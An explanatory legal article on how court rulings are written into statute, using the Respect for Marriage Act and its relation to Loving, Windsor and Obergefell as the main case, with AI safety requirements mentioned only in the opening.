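# Writing court rulings into statute: the Respect for Marriage Act and whether the same method would protect AI safety requirements

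## What does it mean to write a court's rule into a statute?

Codification means enacting, as a statute, a rule that a court first stated. (Lawyers also use the word for sorting existing statutes into an orderly code.) Police officers warn suspects of their right to silence because of a 1966 Supreme Court ruling, and same-sex couples can marry in every state because of another, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, from 2015. Judges who made a rule can also drop it, so a legislature that wants to keep the rule can pass it as a law. Congress did part of this for marriage in the Respect for Marriage Act of 2022, after one of the justices called on the Court to reconsider *Obergefell*. AI safety requirements are legal duties on developers of the most capable AI models, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents. Whether the same method would protect them depends on how far a statute can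 protect a rule from the courts.

### Where a court's rule comes from

When an American court announces a rule, it is nearly always interpreting a constitution, interpreting a statute, or stating common law, the body of rules judges have built case by case where no legislature has acted. The source of the rule determines who can undo it.

Constitutional rulings are the hardest to undo. In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may use a confession made under police questioning in custody only if the police first gave the suspect four warnings, including that he may stay silent and may have a lawyer. Two years later, Congress passed a law that would have allowed any voluntary confession, even without the warnings. The Court considered that law in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), the case of a man indicted for bank robbery who had talked to the FBI without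 hearing the warnings. It held, seven to two, that *Miranda* interpreted the Constitution and that Congress "may not legislatively supersede" such interpretations, so the 1968 law could not override *Miranda*.

Only the Court itself or a constitutional amendment can overturn a constitutional ruling, and amendments are rare. In *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent*, a Congressional Research Service study, Murrill (2018) counted five Supreme Court precedents that amendments had overturned in US history. The statute in *Dickerson* conflicted with the Constitution because it gave suspects less than the Constitution required. But Congress can usually write a constitutional ruling into statute, because a law that gives people the same protection as the Constitution, or more, creates no such conflict. The justices in *Miranda* had invited legislatures to devise their own safeguards,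 so long as these were "at least as effective".

A ruling on what a statute means is much easier to change, because the legislature can rewrite the statute. In 1964 the U.S. Supreme Court read the patent laws to forbid an inventor from collecting royalties on sales made after the patent expired. Stephen Kimble, who had sold Marvel the patent on a web-shooting toy, stood to lose his 3 percent royalty under that reading and asked the Court to overrule it. The Court refused in *Kimble et al. v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that critics of such a ruling "can take their objections across the street" to Congress. Congress had already rejected bills that would have changed the rule, and the majority treated this as another reason to leave it alone.

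Common law ranks lowest, so a legislature can replace it at any time, and judges then apply the replacement. Several states asked federal judges to limit power companies' greenhouse gas emissions under old judge-made rules about pollution that crosses state lines. In *American Electric Power Co. v. Connecticut* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress had displaced any such claim by authorising the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate carbon dioxide. The test, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023), is whether the federal statute "speaks directly" to the issue. *The Death of Common Law* (Entrikin, 2019) opens with the legal historian Alan Watson's view that judge-made law is always subordinate to legislation. Watson adds that this holds even when a court voids a statute, since the judges are only applying a higher piece of legislation, the constitution.

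Each state ranks its own law the same way, with its constitution above its statutes and its statutes above its common law. Valid federal law outranks all of it.

### Overruling

A court overrules one of its own earlier rulings when it decides that the ruling is no longer law. The Supreme Court rarely does this. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* counted 236 rulings that overturned an earlier one, out of 29,202 from the Court's founding through the term that began in 2024. The overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, though 71 of them had lasted a decade or less. These figures are weak evidence of how likely any particular ruling is to be overturned, because the total includes every case the Court decided, and in most of those nobody asked it to overrule anything.

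The justices generally stand by past decisions, a practice lawyers call *stare decisis*. To overrule one, they want a "special justification" beyond the belief that it was wrong. Murrill lists the factors they have weighed: the quality of the earlier reasoning, whether lower courts can apply the rule, whether it fits with related rulings, whether the understanding of the facts has changed, and how much people have come to rely on it. The Court has never explained how much weight each factor carries, so its decisions are difficult to predict. It is also more willing to overrule constitutional decisions than readings of statutes, on the theory that Congress can correct a bad reading of a statute but not of the Constitution.

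When the Court overrules a precedent, protections that rested only on that ruling end. A statute can preserve a protection if its wording states the rule independently of the ruling. Suppose the Court rules that the Constitution entitles every prisoner to a weekly phone call. Ohio then enacts "every prisoner shall have a weekly phone call", and Indiana enacts "prisons shall respect every prisoner's constitutional rights". While the ruling stands, prisoners in both states are entitled to the call. If the Court overrules it, prisoners in Ohio keep that right because the state's statute never depended on the ruling. Indiana's statute remains in force, but it no longer entitles anyone to a weekly phone call.

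### Laws that stay on the books

Judges who find a law unconstitutional refuse to apply it and can order officials not to enforce it, but the text stays in place until the legislature removes it. People often speak of courts "striking down" laws, as if a ruling deleted the text, and *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* (Mitchell, 2018) gave that mistake its name. Federal appeals judge Gregg Costa wrote in an opinion excerpted by Reason, "Courts hold laws unenforceable; they do not erase them." Costa also coined the nickname "zombie laws" for such laws, and *Zombie Laws* (2022) took it as its title. The plainer term is "unenforceable statute," meaning a law still on the books that a court ruling prevents officials from applying.

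If the Court overrules the decision that blocked such a law, officials may apply the old text again without a new vote by legislators. This happened with the minimum wage law for women and minors that Congress passed for Washington, D.C., in 1918. The Court held the law unconstitutional in 1923 and overruled that decision in 1937. The Attorney General then declared the 1918 law in effect without re-enactment (Gordon 1986, *District of Columbia Minimum Wage Law*). Mitchell argues that officials could even pursue people who broke a law while a court order was blocking it, though he allows that some of them would have a defence, such as having relied on the court's decision.

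An old law does not automatically revive when the ruling that blocked it is overturned, and two recent abortion cases came out in opposite ways. Arizona's first territorial legislature banned nearly all abortions in 1864. A court order stopped enforcement in 1973, after the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, but the ban was never repealed, according to a memo from Arizona State University's law school (ASU, 2024). The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in June 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and in April 2024 Arizona's highest court held by four votes to two that the state could enforce the 1864 law. According to Piatt and Goldsmith's *Planned Parenthood v. Hazelrigg* (2024), the judges found no later act that had repealed it, even though the legislature had passed a separate ban on abortions after 15 weeks only months before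 *Dobbs*. Wisconsin had a ban from 1849, but its highest court held by four to three that the legislature had repealed it by implication when it regulated "where, when, and how" doctors may perform abortions, according to JURIST's *Wisconsin Supreme Court strikes down abortion ban from 1800s* (2025). Whether an old law revives therefore depends a good deal on what the legislature has passed in the meantime and on which judges interpret it.

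State bans on same-sex marriage are now unenforceable but still on the books, as Arizona's abortion ban was before 2022. *Marriage Bans* (2026), by the Movement Advancement Project, which tracks state laws affecting LGBTQ people, lists 32 states with such bans as of June 12, 2026, down from 35 in the group's 2022 count. In 24 of the 32, the ban is in both the state constitution and a statute, in three it is only in the constitution, and in five it is only in a statute. Some lists, including The Advocate's *31 states would ban marriage equality if they could*, leave out Iowa because its own supreme court has ruled against its ban, which would stay unenforceable even if *Obergefell* were overturned.

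Virginia's ban is one of the 32. Since 2006 the state's constitution has recognised "only a union between one man and one woman" as a marriage. On November 3, 2026, voters approved an amendment that replaces this with a right to marry. According to the official explanation for voters, the Virginia Department of Elections' *Proposed Constitutional Amendment, Question 2*, the old ban would be enforceable again if the Supreme Court overturned *Obergefell*. The amendment won 57 percent of the vote, by the count in Good Good Good's *Virginia voters enshrined marriage equality into the state's constitution* (2026), the same share that had adopted the ban twenty years earlier. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), so the ban is still in the constitution in December 2026. McFall (2026), in *State constitutions with same-sex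 marriage restrictions after Virginia vote*, counts 27 state constitutions with such language, which will fall to 26 when Virginia's amendment takes effect.

Only Nevada, California, Colorado and Hawaii had repealed constitutional bans on same-sex marriage before Virginia, partly because a state legislature cannot remove a clause of the state constitution by passing an ordinary law. In Virginia, both chambers had to approve the amendment twice before it went to voters. Repealing a statutory ban is simpler, but the bill may still lack the votes. Axios' *Marriage equality could vanish in KS and MO if Obergefell falls* (2025) reports that a Kansas bill to delete the "one man, one woman" wording from the state's statutes failed in 2024 by 43 votes to 61.

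### Three kinds of reversal

How much a statute is worth when the Supreme Court changes course depends on the kind of reversal.

The Court withdraws a protection when it stops requiring a rule and leaves the matter to legislatures, as it did in *Dobbs*. Suppose the Court has long held that the Constitution guarantees a free interpreter to anyone facing eviction, then overrules itself and lets each state decide. A state whose own statute promises an interpreter keeps providing one, while a state without such a statute can stop.

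Here a statute can do everything codification is meant to do. It can provide the missing protection even if the legislature acts late, although people go without it in the meantime. For example, the Indian Citizenship Act of 1924, which is on Senate Democrats' list of statutes responding to the Court, extended citizenship to Native Americans some forty years after the Court began ruling that the Constitution did not.

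Alternatively, the Court may decide that an existing statute requires less than it previously held, which is called a narrowed reading. For example, a federal law might require employers to supply "protective equipment". After years of reading those words to include boots, the Court might decide they cover only helmets and gloves. Workers would immediately lose their right to free boots, and Congress could restore it by amending the law to mention boots.

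Codification doesn't protect a rule from this and arguably creates the exposure, since a rule that moves from a constitutional ruling into a statute becomes a set of words for judges to interpret. The justices' reluctance to revisit statutory rulings, which they showed in *Kimble*, offers some protection, but only once there is a settled reading to protect. Congress can correct a reading only if a majority cares about the issue at the time.

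A statute cannot protect a rule against a constitutional bar, which is a reversal in which the Court holds that the Constitution forbids the rule itself. Suppose the Court once upheld laws against billboards near schools, then overruled that decision and held that such laws violate freedom of speech. If a legislature passed the same ban again, judges would refuse to apply it.

Public-sector union fees are one real example. In 1977 the Court allowed states to make public employees who stayed out of a union pay it a fee for representing them. In *Janus v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2018), the Court overruled that decision and held that such laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. States that had relied on the 1977 decision to pass fee laws could no longer apply them.

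A statute can also be unconstitutional because the legislature lacked the power to pass it. In 1883 the Court refused to apply the parts of the Civil Rights Act of 1875 that banned racial discrimination by private inns, theatres and railroads, holding that Congress had no authority over purely private discrimination. Mitchell notes that Congress has never repealed those provisions. Only a constitutional amendment or a decision overruling the earlier one can remove a constitutional bar like this. In 1941 the Court overruled a 1918 decision that had kept Congress from banning the interstate shipment of goods made with child labour.

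An ordinary statute binds the courts on any matter the Constitution leaves to legislatures, even when judges would have preferred a different rule. It yields to the Constitution as the Supreme Court reads it at the time, and a later legislature can repeal it by the same kind of vote that passed it. Arizona's legislators repealed the state's 1864 abortion ban this way within weeks of the court decision that revived it, and the governor signed the repeal in May 2024, as Boing Boing's *Arizona removes 1864 abortion ban from books* (2024) reports. Legislators can repeal a codified protection by the same procedure.

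## What did the Respect for Marriage Act copy from the Supreme Court's marriage rulings, and what did it leave out?

Congress could draw on three Supreme Court marriage rulings when it wrote the Respect for Marriage Act. *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) stopped states from banning interracial marriage. *United States v. Windsor* (2013) made the federal government honour same-sex marriages that were valid under state law, and *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) gave same-sex couples the right to marry in every state. The Act preserves essentially all of *Windsor* and about half of *Obergefell*. If the Court overruled *Obergefell*, states would still have to honour same-sex marriages from other states but could refuse to marry same-sex couples.

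### Three rulings and the Defense of Marriage Act

Sixteen states still outlawed interracial marriage when the Court decided *Loving*. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected the long-standing argument that such laws treated everyone equally because they punished offenders of every race the same way. As Burton and Yost explain in *What the Respect for Marriage Act does and doesn't mean*, Warren relied on two limits that the Fourteenth Amendment places on states. A ban based on race denied people the equal protection of the laws. It also took away their liberty without due process of law, since marriage is a "fundamental freedom". The last of the sixteen bans stayed on the books, though unenforceable, until 2000.

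The due process ground matters most for what came later. Under a doctrine called substantive due process, the Court has used the clause to protect certain liberties outright, including several that the Constitution never mentions, even though the clause seems to promise only fair procedure. By the 1990s the right to abortion rested on this doctrine alone, whereas *Loving* also rested on equal protection.

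Congress took up same-sex marriage after Hawaii's highest court ruled in 1993 that denying marriage licences to same-sex couples was sex discrimination, which the state would have to justify. Opponents feared that if Hawaii began marrying same-sex couples, every other state would have to recognise the marriages, because the Constitution's Full Faith and Credit Clause requires each state to honour other states' acts, records and judgments. The clause also lets Congress define what effect these have.

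Congress answered with the Defense of Marriage Act (DOMA) of 1996. Section 2 freed states from any duty to recognize same-sex marriages from other states. Section 3 defined marriage, for all federal purposes, as the union of one man and one woman. Once some states began to marry same-sex couples, section 3 denied those couples more than 1,100 federal benefits and protections. That count comes from Luneau's *Respect for Marriage Act*, an explainer for the Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ advocacy group that backed the 2022 bill.

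The Court held section 3 unconstitutional in *Windsor*, by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion drew on equality, liberty and the states' own authority over marriage. Kennedy wrote that DOMA's main effect was to "identify a subset of state-sanctioned marriages and make them unequal". The ruling helped couples whom a state had already married, but it did not give couples a right to marry in a state that refused them, and section 2 of DOMA stayed in force.

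Luneau notes that some legally married couples also still missed out on federal benefits after *Windsor*, because federal laws differ on which state's rules decide whether a couple is married. Some use the rules of the state where the wedding took place. Others, including the Social Security law, use the rules of the state where the couple lives.

In *Obergefell*, fourteen same-sex couples and two men whose same-sex partners had died sued officials in Michigan, Kentucky, Ohio and Tennessee, arguing that the states had wrongly denied them the right to marry or refused to recognise marriages from elsewhere. The trial judges agreed, but a federal appeals court reversed. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment requires every state to license marriages between two people of the same sex and to recognise such marriages lawfully performed in other states. Kennedy again wrote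 for the majority and, according to the National Constitution Center's summary, relied on both due process and equal protection. The ruling also made Section 2 of DOMA unenforceable, though the section stayed in the US Code.

### What *Dobbs* put in doubt

The Supreme Court's *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) ended the constitutional right to abortion and raised the question of which rights the Court might end next. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the opinion should not be taken to "cast doubt on precedents that do not concern abortion". Alito argued that only abortion involves what earlier rulings had called "potential life", that the Court weighs each precedent separately, and that considerations such as how much people rely on a ruling differ for marriage and contraception. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the five in the majority, wrote separately and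 named *Loving* and *Obergefell* among the rulings that *Dobbs* did not threaten.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority opinion in *Dobbs* but went further in a concurrence that no other justice signed. He reasoned that the Due Process Clause guarantees at most a fair process, so any ruling that finds a substantive right in it is "demonstrably erroneous" and the Court has a duty to correct the error. Nobody had asked the Court to do that in *Dobbs*, but Thomas wrote that in future cases it should "reconsider all of this Court's substantive due process precedents". He named three: *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), on married couples' right to use contraceptives; *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), on private sex between consenting adults; and *Obergefell*. He left open whether other parts of the Constitution might support some of these rights.

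It does not mention *Loving* or *Windsor*. *Loving* would survive the end of substantive due process because its equal protection ground would remain. *Obergefell* also cites equal protection, but that may not protect it in the same way, because Thomas objected to that link too. He complained that once the Court declares a right fundamental, it uses equal protection to demand exacting review of any law that withholds the right from others.

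Congress still had reason to worry about *Windsor*. *Windsor* rests partly on due process, so the word "all" could cover it. Section 3 of DOMA was still in the US Code in 2022, so if the Court had overruled *Windsor* then, federal officials could have gone back to applying the old definition of marriage without a new vote in Congress. A column on Verdict, a legal commentary site, argues that Congress could reasonably expect a Court willing to overrule *Obergefell* to overrule *Windsor* too.

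Congress included interracial marriage for reasons that were "more political than legal", according to *The Respect for Marriage Act* (Laycock, Berg and colleagues, 2024), an analysis by four law professors who had written to senators about the bill. It was a provision that everyone could support. The professors also think it helped with the drafting, because protecting both kinds of couple in one law let Congress treat objections to same-sex marriage as honourable without mentioning objections to interracial marriage. One of the Act's findings declares respect for "diverse beliefs about the role of gender in marriage", and no matching finding covers opposition to interracial marriage.

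In assessing the threat to *Obergefell*, the Verdict column gives little weight to Alito's assurance. *Dobbs* rejected the abortion right because it was not deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition, and the same is true of same-sex marriage. Alito, Thomas and Chief Justice John Roberts, who agreed with the result in *Dobbs* but not with overruling *Roe* outright, had all dissented in *Obergefell*. New appointments could also change the Court. These arguments show that the reasoning of *Dobbs* could be extended to marriage, but not that five justices wanted to extend it. In the opinions, only Thomas had asked for that.

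### The Act, clause by clause

Members of Congress had introduced bills under this name since 2009, mainly to repeal DOMA. The 2022 version also covered interracial marriage. A fact sheet by the House Judiciary Committee Democratic Staff, *Support H.R. 8404, the "Respect for Marriage Act"*, listed the bill's aims as repealing DOMA, securing marriage equality "for federal law purposes", and adding protection against people who undermine it while acting under state authority. None of these aims would require states to marry anyone.

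The House passed the bill on July 19, 2022, less than a month after *Dobbs*, by 267 votes to 157, with 47 Republicans joining every Democrat. In the Senate it needed 60 votes to end debate. A bipartisan group of senators added religious protections, and on November 16 the Senate voted 62 to 37 to proceed, with twelve Republicans in favour. The Senate passed the amended bill 61 to 36 on November 29, and the House accepted the changes 258 to 169 on December 8, with 39 Republicans in favour. President Joe Biden signed it on December 13. *What the Respect for Marriage Act does and doesn't do* (Dwyer, ABC News, 2022) describes the law as both a compromise and a backstop.

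The *Respect for Marriage Act* (2022) has eight sections and runs about two pages. It opens with three findings, which praise marriage, declare respect for people with differing beliefs about gender in marriage, and note that millions of people, "including interracial and same-sex couples", have married and enjoyed the rights that come with it. The language about differing beliefs borrows from *Obergefell*, where Justice Kennedy wrote that many opponents of same-sex marriage reason from "decent and honorable" premises. Laycock and colleagues think Congress wrote the finding about existing couples for the justices. Before overruling a precedent, the justices consider, among other factors, whether people have relied on it, and the finding records that people had relied on *Obergefell*.

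Section 3 of the Act repeals section 1738C of Title 28 of the US Code, which contained section 2 of DOMA. That provision let states refuse to recognize same-sex marriages performed in other states. *Obergefell* had already made it unenforceable, so the repeal changed nothing for couples at the time. But if the Court now overruled *Obergefell*, Congress would have to pass a new law to give states that permission again.

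Section 4 replaces the old section 1738C with the opposite rule. No person "acting under color of State law" may deny full faith and credit to another state's acts, records or judicial proceedings concerning a marriage between two individuals on the basis of the spouses' sex, race, ethnicity or national origin. Such a person also may not deny "a right or claim arising from such a marriage" because the state's own law would not recognise the marriage on one of those grounds. These rights and claims include inheritance, spousal support and rights on divorce.

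Lawyers know the phrase "under color of State law" from a civil rights law of 1871. It covers public officials and, very occasionally, private people who act on the government's instructions. Regulation and public money are not enough to make a private body subject to it. Laycock and colleagues cite a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court held that a private school was not acting for the state when it dismissed teachers, even though it got 90 to 99 percent of its funding from government agencies, because no official had directed the dismissals. On that reasoning, a church, a religious college or a wedding photographer has no duties under section 4.

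The clause also forbids only the listed reasons for refusing recognition, so a state may still refuse to recognise a marriage from elsewhere because a spouse was too young or the spouses are close relatives. The Act does not cover polygamous marriages either, because the clause applies only to marriages "between 2 individuals".

Full faith and credit is already a constitutional duty, but state courts have long made a "public policy" exception for some out-of-state marriages, particularly when residents had travelled elsewhere to get around their own state's law. No Supreme Court ruling squarely approves the exception for marriages, according to Verdict, though most observers assumed that states could use it against same-sex couples. The Act removes the exception wherever the objection is to the spouses' sex or race. To do this, Congress relied on the power it had used in DOMA to define the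 effect of one state's records in another. Whether that power extends to removing the exception is a separate constitutional question.

The US Attorney General may sue an official who violates section 4, and so may anyone harmed by the violation. In both cases a federal court can declare what the law requires and order the official to comply. The Act doesn't provide for money damages or lawyers' fees. While *Obergefell* stands, couples can also sue under the 1871 law for damages if their constitutional rights are breached.

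Section 5 replaces DOMA's definition of marriage, in section 7 of Title 1 of the US Code, with a new rule. For any federal law in which marital status matters, a person is married if the marriage is between two individuals and was valid in the state where they married. A marriage from abroad counts if it was valid there and the couple could have married in at least one US state. In deciding whether a marriage was valid, officials may consider only the law that applied when the couple married.

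The Act goes further than *Windsor* did. Two federal programmes can no longer apply the marriage laws of different states to the same couple, because the law of the place of the wedding now governs every programme. A couple from a state with a ban can marry in Minnesota, go home the next day, and file federal taxes as spouses.

The duty on states is narrower than the duty on the federal government. Section 4 covers records from "any other State", which the Act defines to include Washington, D.C., Puerto Rico and the other territories, but no foreign country. If *Obergefell* were overruled, a same-sex couple who had married in Toronto and lived in Alabama would still be married for federal income tax, but section 4 would not require Alabama to treat them as married when one of them died without a will. The definition also means that American Samoa, which before the Act was the only US territory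 that neither performed nor recognised same-sex marriages, must now recognise those from elsewhere in the country.

Sections 6 and 7 contain most of what the Senate added. Nothing in the Act reduces existing protections for religious liberty or conscience under the Constitution or federal law. Nonprofit religious organisations and their employees need not provide services, facilities or goods for the "solemnization or celebration" of a marriage, and nobody can sue them for refusing. The exemption does not cover commercial bakers or florists, who remain subject to whatever state anti-discrimination laws applied to them before.

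Section 7 also prevents the Act from being used to remove benefits that do not arise from a marriage, such as tax-exempt status, grants and accreditation. The worry behind this provision dates from 1983, when the Court upheld the tax authorities' decision to strip Bob Jones University of its exemption because it banned interracial dating among students. At the *Obergefell* argument in 2015, a justice asked whether religious schools that rejected same-sex marriage could lose their exemptions too. Donald Verrilli, arguing for the Obama administration, replied that it was "certainly going to be an issue". Another clause bars reading the Act as requiring or authorising federal recognition of marriages among more than two people.

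Section 8 is a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court finds part of it unconstitutional. Federal recognition could therefore continue even if judges refused to enforce the duty on states.

Set against the three rulings, the Act preserves the following.

| Ruling | What the Court required | What the Act preserves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loving* (1967) | States must let interracial couples marry | Recognition by other states and by the federal government | The duty to marry interracial couples |
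| *Windsor* (2013) | The federal government must honour same-sex marriages that are valid under state law | All of this, with a single rule on which state's law counts | Nothing of substance |
| *Obergefell* (2015), recognition | States must honour same-sex marriages from other states | The duty, for public officials | Damages for couples whom officials turn away |
| *Obergefell* (2015), licensing | States must marry same-sex couples | Nothing | The whole duty |

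### Why Congress left out the duty to marry couples

Commentators who agree on what the Act does still disagree about whether it "codifies" *Obergefell*. Burton and Yost, lawyers at a Minnesota firm, write that the Act "does not codify *Obergefell*", while Laycock and colleagues call it "overwhelmingly about codifying *Obergefell*". Each description fits one of the ruling's two duties. The Act requires states to recognize same-sex marriages performed elsewhere, but it does not require them to license such marriages. If the Act were the only protection, a same-sex couple in a state without a ban would see little change, but a couple in Alabama could not marry at home.

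The usual explanation for the gap is that Congress lacked the power to require states to license same-sex marriages, because regulating marriage is not among the powers the Constitution gives it. Laycock and colleagues conclude that Congress could not impose this requirement without *Obergefell*, and that it did all it could by using the Full Faith and Credit Clause. The Verdict column largely agrees, but cautions that the Act gives no reason for the omission. Congress may regulate interstate commerce, which some aspects of family life affect, but according to the column, the Court would probably hold that defining marriage belongs to the states.

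Mark Brown, a law professor at Capital University in Ohio, disagrees. In *Respect for Marriage Act offers welcome protections but won't codify Obergefell*, a newspaper column published while Congress was considering the bill, Brown (2022) called it a "half-measured" effort and argued that Congress could do more. The Court has allowed Congress to ban racial discrimination in private business since 1964 because it affects interstate commerce, and Brown argued that discrimination against same-sex couples affects commerce in similar ways. In his view, Congress could therefore define marriage itself and issue federal licences, which would override state bans without forcing state clerks to do anything. He added that Congress could use its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment to protect whatever remained of same-sex couples' constitutional rights.

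Congress's enforcement power depends on a constitutional right to enforce, so it would weaken as the Court rejected more of *Obergefell*, just when couples needed it. The commerce argument avoids this problem because it does not depend on *Obergefell*, but the same Court would rule on it. Brown thought that justices willing to drop a fundamental right would also find reasons to block a statute replacing it, but recommended passing the stronger law anyway.

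Politics may explain the gap as well as law does. Twelve Republican senators voted to end debate on a bill that left each state's own marriage rules alone, and supporters had only two votes to spare. Winning those senators' votes for a federal marriage licence that overrode the constitutions of more than half the states would have been much harder. Brown similarly argues that evangelical opposition was still strong among Republicans, and that requiring states to respect one another's records was a smaller demand than requiring equality everywhere.

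When the Court withdraws a protection and leaves the matter to legislatures, Congress may not be the legislature that can restore it. For the licensing half of *Obergefell*, the obvious candidates are the states. After Minnesota's voters rejected a constitutional ban in 2012, its legislature passed a law that has let same-sex couples marry since August 1, 2013. Burton and Yost point out that all four neighbouring states still have bans in their constitutions or statutes. If *Obergefell* were overturned, same-sex couples could still marry in Minnesota under state law, and the federal Act would require the neighbouring states to recognise those marriages.

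The Act also has no provision on contraception or on sex between consenting adults, the subjects of the other two rulings that Thomas named.

### Three couples in Alabama

Alabama illustrates the practical differences. Its 2006 constitutional ban on same-sex marriage is unenforceable under *Obergefell*. Suppose the Court overrules *Obergefell*, Alabama applies its ban again, and the Respect for Marriage Act stays in force.

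A same-sex couple who marry in New York and then move to Alabama remain married in both states. Because the marriage was recorded in another state, Alabama officials may not refuse to honour it, or withhold the rights that come with it, on the ground that the spouses are of the same sex. If one spouse had worked for Alabama and died, the state could not deny the survivor a widow's or widower's benefits on that ground. If officials refused, the survivor could ask a federal court to order them to comply. Federal agencies would treat the couple as married whatever Alabama did, because the marriage was valid in New York.

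Laycock and colleagues read the Act to mean that New York law determines only whether the couple's marriage is valid, and that a later divorce or property dispute falls under the same law Alabama applies to its other married residents. Giving same-sex couples separate rules, even generous ones, would be a form of the discrimination the Act is meant to prevent.

Without *Obergefell*, states would still have to recognise same-sex marriages from other states, although some news reports say they could refuse. The new section 1738C, enacted by section 4 of the Act, forbids that refusal even if a state's constitution bans same-sex marriage, since valid federal law outranks state constitutions. The reports would probably have been right before December 2022, when section 2 of DOMA was still in the Code. Without *Obergefell*, states could refuse to recognise same-sex marriages from foreign countries.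 They could also refuse to recognise those from other states if a court declined to enforce section 4 or Congress repealed it.

Alabama could refuse to marry a same-sex couple who live there, and nothing in the Act would help them. They would have to travel to a state that still married same-sex couples. Brown compares their position to that of patients who have had to cross state lines for an abortion since *Dobbs*.

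Once they came home, they would be in the same position as the couple from New York. Under the older law, residents who left their state to avoid its marriage rules were the most likely to have their marriages ignored when they returned, but Section 4 does not exclude them. The protection depends on at least one state continuing to marry same-sex couples, which seems safe enough given how many have written it into their own law. Still, the trip takes time and money, and a seriously ill partner may not be able to make it.

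A same-sex couple who married in Alabama in 2018 is the hardest case, and such couples may be the most likely to think the Act protects them. For federal purposes, it does. Alabama had to marry same-sex couples in 2018, and under section 5 federal officials may consider only the law that applied when the couple married. If *Obergefell* were overturned, the couple could still file joint federal tax returns and claim Social Security as spouses.

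If the Court overruled *Obergefell*, an opponent might argue that the ban had been part of Alabama's constitution all along, so the 2018 marriage was never valid. The Act's wording makes that difficult to argue, because it refers to the law "applicable at the time the marriage was entered into", and in 2018 no Alabama official could lawfully apply the ban. No court has had to decide the point.

At the state level, the Act does not protect this couple from Alabama, because Section 4 covers only records from "any other State" and their record is Alabama's own. Whether they stayed married under Alabama law would depend on whether the state tried to apply its ban to existing marriages and whether the couple had a legal defence. The Verdict column does not answer either question. Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Dobbs* says the Constitution forbids a state from punishing people for abortions that took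 place before the decision. This gives the couple only limited support, because ending a marriage is not a punishment in that sense.

Alabama would therefore have a firm federal duty to the couple from New York but none to a couple it had married itself. Moving away might not help the Alabama couple, because full faith and credit generally means giving a record the effect it has in its home state. If Alabama had declared their marriage void, officials in Georgia could argue that there was no marriage to recognise. The couple could protect themselves by marrying again in a state that allowed it, which would bring them under section 4. But the new marriage would date from the second wedding, and their rights to a pension or a house acquired since 2018 might depend on the first.

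## Would the Act hold if the Supreme Court overruled Obergefell?

The Respect for Marriage Act would matter most if the Supreme Court overruled *Obergefell*, and the same justices would then decide whether the Act itself was constitutional. Its duty on federal agencies to recognise same-sex marriages would probably fare better than its duty on states. The federal duty rests on Congress's control over its own laws, which is about as secure as any federal power. The duty on states rests on the Full Faith and Credit Clause. Most scholars who have written about that duty expect it to survive, but with less confidence.

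### Federal recognition

Federal tax, immigration and pension laws use the word "married", and Congress can define the terms in its own laws. Michael Dorf, the Cornell law professor who wrote the Verdict column, thinks the Court should "pretty clearly" uphold this part of the Act. Before DOMA, federal law generally took its definition of marriage from the states, and Dorf thinks the new rule essentially restores that arrangement.

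An opponent might cite *Windsor* against the Act, since the Court struck down DOMA's federal definition of marriage partly out of respect for the states' authority over it. Ilya Somin, a law professor who had signed a brief making that federalism argument in *Windsor*, considered whether the Act had the same flaw in *Federalism and the Respect for Marriage Act*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy. His answer was "definitely not", because DOMA imposed one national definition on states that disagreed with it, whereas the new rule accepts whatever marriages a state creates. If anything, Somin thought, the House bill deferred too much to the states, because federal agencies would have had to recognise polygamous marriages if Utah ever legalised them. The Senate's version prevented this by limiting the rule to marriages between two people.

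The rule requires nothing of Alabama, though the state could still complain that federal agencies treat some of its residents as married against its own law. To strike down the rule, the Court would have to hold that the Constitution forbids Congress from counting these couples as married, which is a much bigger step than holding that the Constitution doesn't require it.

### Recognition by other states

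The Full Faith and Credit Clause orders states to honour one another's acts, records and judgments. Its second sentence lets Congress pass general laws on how these "shall be proved, and the Effect thereof". Section 4 of the Act depends on this power to legislate on their effect.

Without legislation from Congress, the clause requires less than its wording suggests. It protects court judgments most strongly. Sachs and Sanders, in *Article IV, Section 1*, a set of commentaries for the National Constitution Center, give the example of a gambling debt: once a court in one state has ruled that the gambler owes the money, the winner can collect it even in a state where gambling is a crime. The clause protects statutes less. Two states with conflicting laws cannot both give way, so a court can usually apply its own state's law if the state has enough connection to the dispute. Other public records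 get some recognition but not always full effect. For example, a fishing licence from one state does not let its holder fish in another.

Marriage is hard to place among these. It settles the status of two particular people, as a judgment does, but the rules on who may marry are a state's policy. Judges mostly treated marriage as policy, so they allowed states the public policy exception. Laycock and colleagues ask whether a wedding performed by a judge counts as a judicial proceeding. Steve Sanders, a law professor at Indiana University, has argued that the clause should protect marriages even without a statute, because spouses' rights over property, children and inheritance depend on them. Most scholars disagree. If they are right, overruling *Obergefell* would leave recognition dependent on how far Congress's power over "effect" extends.

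Considerable history supports a broad reading of that power. The Heritage Foundation's *Full Faith and Credit Clause* quotes a delegate to the Constitutional Convention who warned that the clause would be nearly useless "if the Legislature were not allowed to declare the effect". *Full Faith and Credit for Dummies*, a law review article, discusses an early case in which Chief Justice John Marshall also distinguished the faith and credit that the Constitution itself commands from the effect, which Congress may prescribe. Even court judgments get some of their force in other states from Congress. When the Supreme Court held in 1813 that a judgment is as conclusive in other states as in the state that issued it, it was interpreting a 1790 statute.

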